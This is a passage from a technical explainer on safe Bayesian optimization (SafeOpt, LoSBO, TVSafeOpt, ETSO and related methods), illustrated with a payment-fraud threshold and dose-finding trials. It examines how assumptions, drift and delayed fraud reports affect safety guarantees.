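Imagine two companies that have only run θ = 0.30. At the first, harm is 1.2 at every setting. At the second, harm is 1.2 at 0.30 but jumps to 50 at 0.31. As long as both stay at 0.30, their data follow the same distribution, so any tuning method is equally likely to try 0.31 at either company. If the method must keep the second company safe with probability 1 − δ, it can try 0.31 with probability at most δ. The first company then almost never gets to loosen its threshold, although doing so would not increase harm.

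Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, also say that no algorithm can succeed without them.

The random checks described in the previous section get around this argument, but only by accepting some real harm from the untried range.

### Checking the assumptions

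SafeOpt's theorem rests on five main assumptions, apart from the requirement that the harm function stay the same during tuning.

| Assumption | How to check it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The seed setting is safe | Examine long records from that setting | The first trial may break the limit |
| The kernel suits the harm function | Predict results at settings already tried, then compare | Intervals may be too narrow, or too wide to certify anything |
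| The RKHS norm bound is high enough | Data can show that it is too low, but never that it is high enough | Intervals may miss the true harm |
| The Lipschitz constant is high enough | Count cases in each score range, or use a realistic simulation | An unsafe setting may pass |
| The noise averages zero and has a known size | Repeat trials at one setting | A lucky result may pass for low harm |

Another warning sign in SafeOpt is that a setting's confidence intervals from different rounds have no value in common, which means at least one of them was wrong. This can happen by bad luck, but it may also mean that an assumption is false, so the company should stop and investigate.

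The norm bound is the hardest of the five to supply. Roughly, the RKHS norm measures how much a function varies, on a scale set by the kernel. For a function built by adding up copies of the kernel centred at settings θ_i with weights a_i, the norm is:

‖f‖ = √( Σ_i Σ_j a_i × a_j × k(θ_i, θ_j) )

With the kernel from the payment example, a function that drops from 1 to −1 between two settings 0.30 apart can have a norm of 1.4. If it drops that far within 0.05, its norm must be at least 4.1.

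Under many common kernels, every function on a finite list of settings has a finite norm, but the company needs a numerical upper bound. In the payment example, the model starts from a predicted harm of 3.0 and the first week gives about 1.2, so the norm is probably at least 1.8. It could still be 50 if harm spikes narrowly between two tested settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a reliable upper bound.

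A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret. Engineers may be able to derive one from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and the payment company can get one by counting payments. In the earlier example, 3 in every 100 payments scored between 0.30 and 0.35. If they are spread evenly over that range, harm can rise by at most 60 per unit of θ, even if all of them are fraudulent. With L = 60 and an upper bound of 1.2 at 0.30, the company can certify a threshold of 0.31 but none looser. The values of 5 and 20 used earlier allow larger steps, but they depend on an assumption about how many of those payments are honest.

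Estimating L from trials is circular, because the trials that would reveal a steep rise in harm have to be safe already.

The noise assumption can fail even when every label is correct. If 600 frauds a week arrive independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 24. If they arrive in coordinated batches of 20, the standard deviation is about 110. A company that assumed independence would make its confidence intervals less than a quarter as wide as they should be.

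### What happens when engineers fix β at 2

The multiplier β in the original theorem is so large that engineers rarely use it. Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced it with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for drones, and other groups used 3 or 4. Such values can work well, but the theorem no longer applies. A company also can't tune β by waiting for breaches, because β is meant to prevent them.

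Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether intervals with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a known norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied widely between functions. They say the data came from only a quarter of the range they checked, so some of these misses may have been far from any data.

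They then ran SafeOpt itself. They set a limit that made part of each function's range safe and part unsafe, and started each run from a random safe setting. They calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10%. With β = 2, SafeOpt broke the limit in an average of 3.95% of runs across the 100 functions. On the worst function, it did so in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

The paper also tested a version with a properly computed multiplier, called Real-β-SafeOpt, and a new method called LoSBO. The figures below are percentages. Performance measures how far the final setting had moved from the limit towards the best possible value.

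| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a breach, average | Runs with a breach, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Computed β, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Computed β, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Computed β, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

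This case uses artificial functions whose norm the researchers chose. It shows that β = 2 can fail badly even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are right, but not how often real systems fail, because nobody knows how closely their harm functions resemble the artificial ones.

### Computing the multiplier

Real-β-SafeOpt uses a newer formula that gives much smaller multipliers than the 2015 theorem. When the noise variance λ assumed by the model is below 1, the formula is:

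β_t = B + (R / √λ) × √( log det(I + K_t / λ) + 2 × log(1/δ) )

R describes the size of the noise. K_t is a table of the kernel's values for every pair of trials so far, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. After one week at θ = 0.30 in the payment example, the second term is about 3.5, and the company adds its norm bound B. These are the results when it certifies each setting from that setting's own upper bound:

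| Choice of β | β | Upper bound at 0.30 | Loosest permitted setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Computed, B = 3 | 6.5 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Computed, B = 10 | 13.5 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| 2015 formula, B = 3 | 155 | 9.0 | 0.30, as the seed |

With B = 10, the company can't take a single step after the first week. This is probably why so many runs in the test failed to start, even with the correct norm. A stricter δ matters less, because the formula uses its logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00125, to cover 40 merchants, raises the multiplier from 6.5 to 7.4 when B = 3. This still pushes the upper bound at 0.31 just over the limit until the company has more data.

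A computed multiplier also depends on having the right kernel. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues set the model's length scale four times too long, which corresponds to a much smoother function. They report breaches in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function's breach rate can't be lower than the average. Either one is far above the 1% that δ allowed in that test.

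### Using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, avoids the norm bound altogether. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. If y_{t−1} is the harm measured in the last trial, the new safe set is:

S_t = S_{t−1}, together with all θ′ such that y_{t−1} + E + L × |θ_{t−1} − θ′| ≤ c

The true harm at the tested setting is at most y_{t−1} + E, and moving to θ′ can raise it by at most L times the distance between the two settings, so every setting that passes is safe. If both assumptions hold, the guarantee is certain and needs no δ.

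LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which safe setting to try next. A poor choice of kernel or β may slow the search, but it can't make a trial unsafe. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely while the system runs.

Suppose the payment company measures a harm of 1.2 in its first week and uses L = 5 and E = 0.25, where E is five standard deviations of the noise. It can then certify settings up to 0.41. A safe setting close to the limit will sometimes produce a measurement above the limit, so Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E if such false alarms cause serious problems. With E = 0.50, the company could certify settings only up to 0.36, and no measurement at a newly certified setting would exceed the limit as long as the noise stayed within 0.25.

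For weekly fraud counts, however, no useful bound E is certain to hold, since a large attack could come in any week, so the guarantee again holds only with high probability. LoSBO also certifies settings from one measurement at a time, so a second week at 0.30 doesn't reduce E. To benefit from averaging, the company would have to treat several weeks as one longer trial.

LoSBO performed best in the test and had no breaches, but its Lipschitz constant was calculated from the true function, which no company knows. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO will explore everything it could. They suspect that it fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they found none in their experiments.

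### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm bound but tries to estimate it during tuning. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, begin with the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction. This is usually too low, because the prediction is smoother than the true function, so they train a small neural network on artificial functions to correct it. As a check, the method generates many random functions that fit the data so far, and calculates the average of their norms plus a margin for sampling error. If the network's estimate is below this value, the method generates more functions, and if the estimate is still too low, it multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

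The theorem in *PACSBO* assumes that the true function's norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. This can fail if the true function is very rough, there are few data points and the random functions are too smooth. The theorem covers only the norm estimate. It does not prove that the trials are safe, which the paper leaves to future work. In one simulation, both PACSBO and SafeOpt started by assuming that the function was smoother than it was. SafeOpt violated the safety limit, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe.

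*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a successor published the following year, supplies the missing proof. Its method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and uses a value near the top of the list instead of the average. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the theorem guarantees that a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, with a further 1% allowance for an unlucky draw of random functions. A company that wanted 95% would need stricter settings.

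In a check on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a breach. But both the method and the check used randomly generated functions, and the theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as their norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. A payment company would have to believe that its harm function is typical of the randomly generated ones.

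### Unusual noise and sudden jumps

Most of these methods assume that extreme errors are very rare and that the noise is equally large at every setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces these assumptions with a noise distribution that a computer can sample. This distribution may produce frequent extremes and may change with the setting. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many noise values and uses the largest as its bound on the noise. With a 10% chance of an error above this bound and the paper's other parameter values, the algorithm needs 71 draws for one measured quantity before the first trial and slightly more before each later one.

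That 10% applies to the noise in a single trial, so a company planning many trials should choose a much smaller figure. The company also needs to know the noise distribution and the RKHS norm. The payment company could use years of weekly results at 0.30, but those results may not reflect the noise at 0.46, where fraudsters may behave differently. The intervals use a worst-case error for every past trial. Tokmak and colleagues have not proved that the method always finishes in finite time.

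In the simulation with frequent extremes, the new method stayed safe and a conventional one broke the limit. But the conventional method was set to expect noise of about 0.00001, when the actual scale of the noise was one fifth of the parameter's value. The test shows the danger of badly underestimating noise, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when only the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong.

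Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do without both a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant. They describe the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen shapes, with random weights:

h(θ) = Σ_r w_r × φ_r(θ)

The computer draws thousands of such functions and adjusts each one to fit the data, allowing for noise. At every setting, their lowest and highest values become the lower and upper bounds. For the payment company's 71 candidate settings and two functions, harm and reward, the method would need about 6,500 draws per round to reach 95% probability with 99% confidence. The shapes φ_r may include sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant would rule out or make very hard to handle. A jump could occur if many fraudsters had learned to produce payments that score exactly 0.40.

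The method tuned a real pendulum without breaking the safety limit. Its guarantee depends on the choice of shapes and weights, because it assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the company leaves jumps out of those shapes and its harm function has one, the bounds can miss it, and the company may first discover the jump when a trial breaks the limit.

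## When conditions change after a setting is certified

The guarantees so far assume that the harm function stays the same during tuning. A payment company can't count on this. Its mix of payments changes, for example when gift cards become popular in December. After it retrains its scoring model, a score of 0.40 means something different. Fraudsters change their methods, sometimes in response to the threshold.

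Standard SafeOpt never widens a confidence interval, so its safe set never shrinks, as Berkenkamp and colleagues prove. Suppose the company certifies a threshold of 0.46 in spring with an upper bound of 1.7 on harm, and harm at that threshold reaches 2.4 in December. The bound stays at 1.7 or below, so the company may keep using 0.46. It could detect the change if a December interval lay entirely above the spring one, but the spring results pull down the Gaussian process's estimate, so it may detect the change late.

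### How long a certificate lasts

To let certificates expire, the company needs an assumption about how fast harm can change over time. Let D be a drift limit, the most that the harm at any setting can change from one week to the next:

|g_{t+1}(θ) − g_t(θ)| ≤ D

An upper bound u(θ) then rises by D each week without new data, and the setting stays certified for n more weeks as long as:

u(θ) + n × D ≤ c

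With D = 0.1, an upper bound of 1.2 and a limit of 2.0, the certificate lasts eight weeks. A setting whose upper bound is already 2.0 loses its certificate immediately.

The permitted range shrinks in the meantime. With L = 5, as before, this is what happens if the company gets no new results after measuring 0.30:

| Weeks since the result | Upper bound at 0.30 | Loosest permitted setting |
|---|---|---|
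| 0 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 2.1 | None |

The loosest settings expire first because the company had used up all their slack to certify them.

### TVSafeOpt

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, built this kind of ageing into SafeOpt. Their method, TVSafeOpt, lets the drift limit D_t differ from week to week. It widens the old interval at both ends before intersecting it with the new one:

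C_t(θ) = [ℓ_{t−1}(θ) − D_{t−1}, u_{t−1}(θ) + D_{t−1}] ∩ Q_t(θ)

The safe set also needs room for one more week of change:

S_t = all θ′ such that u_t(θ) + L × |θ − θ′| + D_t ≤ c for some θ in S_{t−1}

After the first result at 0.30, TVSafeOpt would permit settings up to 0.44, and SafeOpt up to 0.46. The difference matters more near the limit. In the earlier example, where each weekly upper bound was 0.10 above the true harm, the company reached 0.56 with SafeOpt. With the same harm and D = 0.1, TVSafeOpt would stop at about 0.53, even if conditions never changed.

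The safe set can now shrink or even become empty. It may be empty because no setting is safe any more, or because the bounds have become too wide to certify one. In either case the algorithm stops. A researcher can end an experiment there, but a payment company still has to decide what to do with the next payment.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted setting respects the limit at every time step. They make the usual assumptions about the noise and the Lipschitz constant, and also assume a norm bound for the harm as a function of both setting and time, and a correct D_t for every step. Their method requires a safe seed only at the start, whereas the other time-varying methods in their comparison require one at all times.

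The second theorem, about finding a good setting, applies only once conditions have stopped changing. It compares the result with what the company could reach if its measurements were off by ε plus the sum of all the drift limits. If harm may drift by 0.1 a week for ten weeks and then settles, that sum is 1.0. Adding this sum and ε = 0.10 to the starting harm of 1.1 at 0.30 gives 2.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than the seed setting.

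### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem with two parameters, in which the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth every 50 steps. The starting point was inside the disc at first but outside it at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt always classified the starting point as safe. An event-triggered method, which resets when it detects a change, correctly classified the point as unsafe at step 30 but not at step 170. TVSafeOpt classified it correctly at both steps.

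Over five runs, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 99.99% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, and the event-triggered method's contained 84.4% fewer. TVSafeOpt covered 21% less of the truly safe region than SafeOpt but still did better on reward, because SafeOpt kept relying on old results.

The other test simulated three gas compressors under changing demand and wear. Compared with SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt permitted 70.4% fewer unsafe settings, but it covered 39.3% less of the safe region and its total shortfall from the best possible reward was 42.1% larger. Li and colleagues conclude that TVSafeOpt ensures safety in this case, but its safe sets still contained some unsafe settings. These figures count the settings each method permitted, whether or not it ran them.

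### Where the drift limit comes from

The company could check its records from 0.30 for the largest weekly change in harm. This is weak evidence about the drift at 0.46, because the screen has always blocked payments that score between 0.30 and 0.46. Changes next month could also be larger than any on record. In the payment stream that Tan, Ma and Zhang studied, the week of the coordinated attack had more than twice as many confirmed frauds as any other. A similar jump could raise the harm at 0.30 from 1.1 to about 2.5 within a week. A drift limit of 1.4 would allow for this, but then the company couldn't certify even its seed setting for the following week.

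*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) notes that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee. For slow changes, the simplest version of their method tightens the limit by D, then picks the setting that would have been best under the previous round's conditions. With D = 0.1, the company would choose the loosest θ whose harm last week was at most 1.9. Under their assumptions, harm stays within the original limit in every round.

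But those assumptions are demanding. The harm must be a convex function of the settings, and after each round the operator must learn the harm of every setting, not just the one it ran. The operator of a fraud screen doesn't learn the harm of settings looser than the one in use. The performance guarantee also requires the total change to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it wouldn't hold if harm kept drifting by 0.1 every week.

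Some changes happen on a known date. If the company installs a new scoring model that gives every payment a score 0.05 lower, keeping θ at 0.46 has the same effect as raising it to 0.51 under the old model. The company can correct for a uniform shift by moving θ to 0.41. But a new model usually also ranks payments differently, and it will approve some kinds of payment that the old model blocked. The company has no fraud labels for these, so it can't transfer the old certificate to the new model by rescoring its records.

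### Letting the model forget gradually

Li and colleagues also describe a version of TVSafeOpt that needs neither L nor D. It certifies each setting from its own upper bound and relies on the kernel to make old results less informative. The kernel multiplies the correlation between two settings by a correlation between two times:

k = k_setting(θ, θ′) × exp(−(t − t′)² / (2τ²))

The time scale τ controls how quickly old measurements lose weight in the model. Li and colleagues used τ = 15 steps for the safety function in their artificial test. With τ = 15 weeks in the payment company's model, and β = 2, the upper bound at 0.30 rises from 1.30 to about 1.95 after five weeks and 2.11 after six, so the certificate lasts five weeks. But the company now has to know τ, and if the value it uses is too large, the certificate lasts longer than it should.

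The company also has to choose what the model predicts without any data. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) explains that a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data. In the example, the model starts from a predicted harm of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so forgetting moves the upper bound towards 5.0 and makes the company more cautious. If the model had started from 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the bound would move towards 1.8, and every setting would count as safe once the data were old enough.

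Later work adapts the time kernel to particular sources of change. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) covers several machines that tune themselves at once, each with access only to its neighbours' settings. The reward for each machine appears to change over time because distant machines are changing their settings. The researchers expected these changes to be roughest midway through tuning, when each machine has many permitted settings but hasn't settled on one, so their kernel allows faster change then. A payment company could face a similar problem when card issuers adjust their own fraud screens. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, including one of a vehicle platoon, and assume that a norm bound is known.

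The choice of trials can also allow for ageing. In *Future-Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems Using Gaussian Processes*, Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2025) select trials that reduce uncertainty about the system's future states as well as its current state.

### Using only recent data

A simpler response is to throw away old results, as Vishwakarma and colleagues did with their window of recent cases. In the payment example, one week of data gives a margin of 0.10, which shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks. But the average age of the results grows with the window, so the worst-case margin for n weeks is:

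margin = 0.10 / √n + D × (n − 1) / 2

| Weeks in the window | Margin if D = 0.01 | Margin if D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.482 |

If harm can drift by 0.01 a week, the best window is about five weeks. If it can drift by 0.1 a week, the best window is one week, and running the same setting again doesn't narrow the bound at all. Drift therefore limits how precisely the company can know the current harm, however long it keeps measuring.

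A window without the second term in the formula is risky because it treats a five-week-old result as new. Li and colleagues consider existing window methods unsuitable for safety-critical uses because their designers had only performance in mind. With several parameters, a window also discards the evidence for settings the company hasn't run recently. To keep those settings available, the company would have to rerun them from time to time.

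### Detecting a change and returning to the seed setting

The company could also keep all its data until something looks wrong. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, combined SafeOpt with an alarm of this kind in a method called ETSO, the event-triggered method in Li and colleagues' comparison. The alarm sounds when a result y_t is too far from the model's prediction:

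|y_t − μ(θ_t)| > κ_t

The alarm level κ_t depends on the noise and on how uncertain the model is about the setting. After an alarm, ETSO discards its old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. ETSO doesn't need a drift limit. Its underlying trigger comes from *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema et al., 2025), which covers cases where nobody knows exactly how conditions will change but doesn't deal with safety.

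Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four control gains of a small quadcopter and then changed another part of its controller. In simulation, the quadcopter crashed in all 50 runs when SafeOpt was still exploring at the time of the change. It never crashed with ETSO, or with a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring and kept its chosen setting. In tests on the real quadcopter, after a larger change, it crashed in two of ten runs with each version of SafeOpt and in none with ETSO, but that difference is too small to show much with so few runs.

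Every change in these tests came after ETSO's learning period, when detection is easier. During the learning period, ETSO runs settings with uncertain results, so the alarm level is high and only a large change sets off the alarm.

Slow changes can also go undetected by the alarm. Suppose the company has just measured a harm of 1.80 and sounds the alarm when a weekly result differs by more than 0.25 from the average of the earlier ones. If harm rises by 0.1 a week, it reaches 2.1 after three weeks, but the average has risen to 1.90, so the difference is only 0.20. The alarm sounds after five weeks, when harm is 2.3 and the company has been over the limit for three weeks. A sudden jump to 2.6 would trigger the alarm after one week, by which time the company would have approved 1,300 fraudulent payments. ETSO's safety proof avoids this problem by assuming that the system survives the first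 trial after a change and that the alarm detects every change that matters.

A more sensitive alarm would sound more often by mistake. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the company would restart two or three times a year for no reason. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.46 let through at least 800 more honest payments a week than the seed setting of 0.30, so every week back at the seed setting turns away hundreds of honest customers. In the compressor study, Li and colleagues couldn't use the event-triggered method because constant changes kept triggering the alarm and the method's safe set soon became empty.

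Some newer methods allow a few violations. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) deals with a mix of users that drifts between episodes and requires performance to stay acceptable relative to a control group. With high probability, its method limits the number of violations, but it doesn't rule them out. This may be reasonable for testing a website's layout, but it's harder to defend if each violation costs someone money.

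### When the seed setting becomes unsafe

Returning to the seed setting helps only if that setting is still safe. ETSO assumes that its backup controller works under all conditions, which is plausible for a drone whose manufacturer supplies cautious settings. After each alarm, it also calculates a new safety limit from the backup's latest performance. A payment company couldn't copy this step, because if a large batch of stolen cards raised the harm at 0.30 from 1.1 to 2.4, the company would raise its limit to allow the harm caused by the attack.

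A company can tighten its fraud screen using evidence from the current week, because once the labels are in, it can count how much fraud each stricter threshold would have let through. Suppose that 1,200 fraudulent payments got through, of which 950 scored below 0.25 and 700 below 0.20. The harm at 0.25 would have been 1.9, which leaves no room for further drift once the company adds a margin of 0.10. The harm at 0.20 would have been 1.4, which leaves room for a further rise of 0.5 after the same margin. The company should therefore move to 0.20 rather than back to 0.30.

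If the attack gets worse, the company can keep lowering θ, if necessary until it blocks everything. Other systems need a different last resort, such as having a doctor examine every scan. An alarm system whose reviewers are already overloaded may have no such option, because a stricter threshold can make them miss more frauds. The company should choose its last resort before tuning starts and check regularly that it still works.

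## Harm that shows up late

To tighten its screen after an attack, the payment company has to count frauds, but it can only count the ones it has heard about. A cardholder has to notice a payment they didn't make and dispute it with their bank, which takes the money back from the merchant in a chargeback. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes Microsoft's database of online sales, which marks every new transaction as not fraudulent and changes the entry if a chargeback arrives. A recent week therefore tends to show less fraud than it had.

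Other outcomes take even longer to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites delays of several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions.

### Approving the next step too early

Suppose the company runs θ = 0.46 for one week and approves 920 fraudulent payments out of 50,000. The harm is 1.84 per 100, just within the limit of 2.0. Fraud reports take up to 12 weeks to arrive, and after 30 days the company has only 40% of them, or 368. The upper bound on reported fraud is then 0.8 per 100. If the company treats this as the upper bound on harm, it seems to have a slack of 1.2 per 100. With L = 5, it can loosen θ by 1.2 / 5 = 0.24, to 0.70.

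Let w(s) be the share of eventual reports that arrive within s days of a payment. On average, the reported rate after s days is w(s) × g(θ), so the company has to divide by w(s) to get an upper bound on the harm itself:

u(θ) = u_reported(θ, s) / w(s)

Here that gives 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0, which leaves no slack at all. The table follows the same trial over time, with invented figures for how quickly the reports arrive:

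| Time since the trial | Reports received | Upper bound on reported fraud | Step allowed without correction | Corrected upper bound | Step allowed with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.16 | None |
| 30 days | 40% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 2.00 | None |
| 8 weeks | 75% | 1.47 | 0.10 | 1.96 | None |
| 12 weeks | 100% | 1.94 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 0.01 |

Without the correction, the company takes its biggest steps when it knows least.

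The error also compounds. Suppose harm rises by 0.03 for each 0.01 increase in θ, so that it is 2.56 at θ = 0.70. A week at 0.70 lets through 1,280 frauds, but 30 days later the upper bound on reported fraud is only 1.10, and the uncorrected rule allows a further step to 0.88. A week at 0.88 lets through another 1,550 frauds. The reports from the trial at 0.70 don't push the upper bound above 2.0 until about eight weeks after the trial. A company that always decides after 30 days is in effect using a limit of 2.0 / 0.4 = 5.0.

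SafeOpt's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each result equals the true harm plus noise that averages zero. The method also keeps the mistake, because its safe set never shrinks. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) builds its safe set the same way. The early reports from 0.46 gave an interval from 0.67 to 0.80, and the last reports give one from 1.74 to 1.94. The intervals don't overlap, which is a clear warning, but by the time the last reports arrive, the company has already run 0.70 and 0.88.

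When recently reported fraud fell at Microsoft, banks and manual reviewers became less cautious and were then likely to let more fraud through. A misleadingly low early count could therefore weaken the checks that come after the company's own screen.

### Waiting for the reports or correcting for them

The simplest remedy is to use only payments that are at least 12 weeks old. If conditions don't change, the original guarantee still holds, and the company can keep running certified settings while it waits. But each expansion now takes 13 weeks, one for the trial and 12 for the reports. The four expansions that took SafeOpt from 0.30 to 0.56 in the earlier example would take a year instead of a month.

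Waiting works badly if conditions change. With a drift limit of 0.1 a week, an upper bound of 1.2 lasts eight weeks, so it expires four weeks before the company has the data to calculate it. The certificate would last 12 weeks only if harm could drift by at most 0.067 a week. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the same dilemma at Microsoft, where a policy based only on complete data is already out of date, but incomplete data can be misleading.

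The company could instead base decisions on the corrected bound, estimating w(s) from older weeks whose reports are complete. This is somewhat less precise than waiting for all the reports. With 368 reports after 30 days, the margin for chance is 0.16 after correction, compared with 0.10 once all 920 are in.

A wrong value of w(s) does more damage. The 368 reports imply a harm of 1.84 if 40% of reports have arrived and 2.45 if only 30% have, and only later reports can show which is right. The company should therefore divide by a lower confidence bound on w(s) and split δ between the two bounds. If w(30) could be as low as 0.35, the upper bound on harm becomes 2.29.

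The records of reporting times were also collected at θ = 0.30. The frauds that a looser screen lets through may take longer to surface, for example if thieves use cards whose owners rarely check their statements. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the safety constraint contains estimated parts and nobody observes its true value. Most earlier safe methods that allow for noisy constraints assume a known amount of measurement noise, and that assumption doesn't cover an error in w(s).

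A cap on pending expansions limits the damage if the correction is wrong. Suppose the company may go only one step beyond what complete reports support. The cap doesn't certify that step as safe, so the company might still run a harmful trial at 0.70, but it would have to wait for complete reports on 0.70 before trying 0.88.

### Patients still under observation

Cancer researchers have worked on the problem of late harm for longer, because some treatments cause toxic reactions months later. The continual reassessment method gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target. In its original form, it can use a patient's data only after follow-up is complete, as *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* explains. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*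 describes a trial that recruits one patient every seven days and observes each for 28 days. When the fifth patient joins, three earlier outcomes may still be pending. Suspending recruitment makes the trial longer and more expensive, while ignoring late reactions makes a dose look safer than it is.

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method, which gives partly observed patients a partial weight. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* sets out the model. Let p(d) be the probability that dose d causes a dose-limiting toxicity at some point in the observation period. The probability that it has done so by now is:

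G(d, w) = w × p(d)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as follow-up continues. The researchers start from a guess a_d for the toxicity of each dose, and one number b adjusts all the guesses together:

p(d) = a_d^exp(b)

If b = 0, the guesses don't change. If b = −0.2, a guess of 10% rises to 15% and one of 25% to 32%. To estimate b, the method combines b's prior distribution with a likelihood, in which each patient with a toxicity contributes a factor G and each patient without one contributes 1 − G. The rule for choosing the next dose stays the same.

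*Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* gives the patient weights for a trial that combines radiotherapy with the drug AZD6738. A patient without a toxicity has a weight of 60% after eight weeks, 80% after 12 weeks and 100% after 52 weeks, and the weight rises linearly between these points. A patient who has a toxicity gets full weight from that moment.

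Suppose ten patients receive the same dose. Two have a toxicity, two complete the year without one, and six have reached eight weeks without one. Taking this dose alone and leaving out the prior, the estimates are:

| Treatment of the six unfinished patients | Estimated toxicity |
|---|---|
| Count them as having finished safely | 20% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Give each a weight of 60% | 28% |

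Leaving out patients who are still being followed and have had no toxicity so far exaggerates the danger, because patients with a toxicity are counted immediately, while those without one are counted only after a year. The payment company would likewise overestimate its fraud rate if it used only payments with a final label, since frauds get their final label first.

The weight has the same role as the share of fraud reports received. With w = 0.4 for all 50,000 payments, the likelihood is highest at 368 / (50,000 × 0.4), or 1.84%, the same as the earlier corrected estimate. A wrong weight therefore makes the estimate wrong, just as a wrong share of reports does. Giving a patient a weight of 60% at eight weeks means assuming that 60% of toxicities have appeared by then. If the true share were 30%, the estimate for these ten patients should be 38%, well above a typical target.

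The AZD6738 trial also requires at least eight weeks of follow-up for the last patient in each cohort, so it combines weighting with a minimum wait. A payment company could do the same by ignoring all reports in the first month, when w(s) is small and a slight error in it changes the bound a lot.

Researchers have adopted the time-to-event method mainly where late reactions matter. *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* describes trials of the drug olaparib in lung, breast, and head and neck cancer. The lung cancer trial began with the older 3 + 3 design and switched to the time-to-event method so that late toxicities would count. The other two trials used the method from the start. But like the original continual reassessment method, the time-to-event method aims for the target toxicity rate and doesn't keep an upper bound on toxicity below that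 rate.

### Bayesian optimization with delayed results

Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, adapted GP-UCB to results that arrive after a random delay, so that new trials can start while older ones are pending. The model needs some value for each pending result, and they use the lowest possible reward:

ỹ_s = y_s if the result of trial s has arrived within m further trials, and 0 otherwise

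A film service counts a recommendation as "not watched", a reward of zero, until the viewer responds. This lowers the predicted reward near settings whose results are pending, so the search tries other settings instead of repeating them. For harm, though, zero is the most favourable value. A company that recorded zero harm while results were pending would be doing what Microsoft's default label does.

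Their first theorem shows what the model then estimates. If f is the reward function and ρ_m is the probability that a result arrives within m trials, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

|μ(θ) − ρ_m × f(θ)| ≤ ν × σ(θ)

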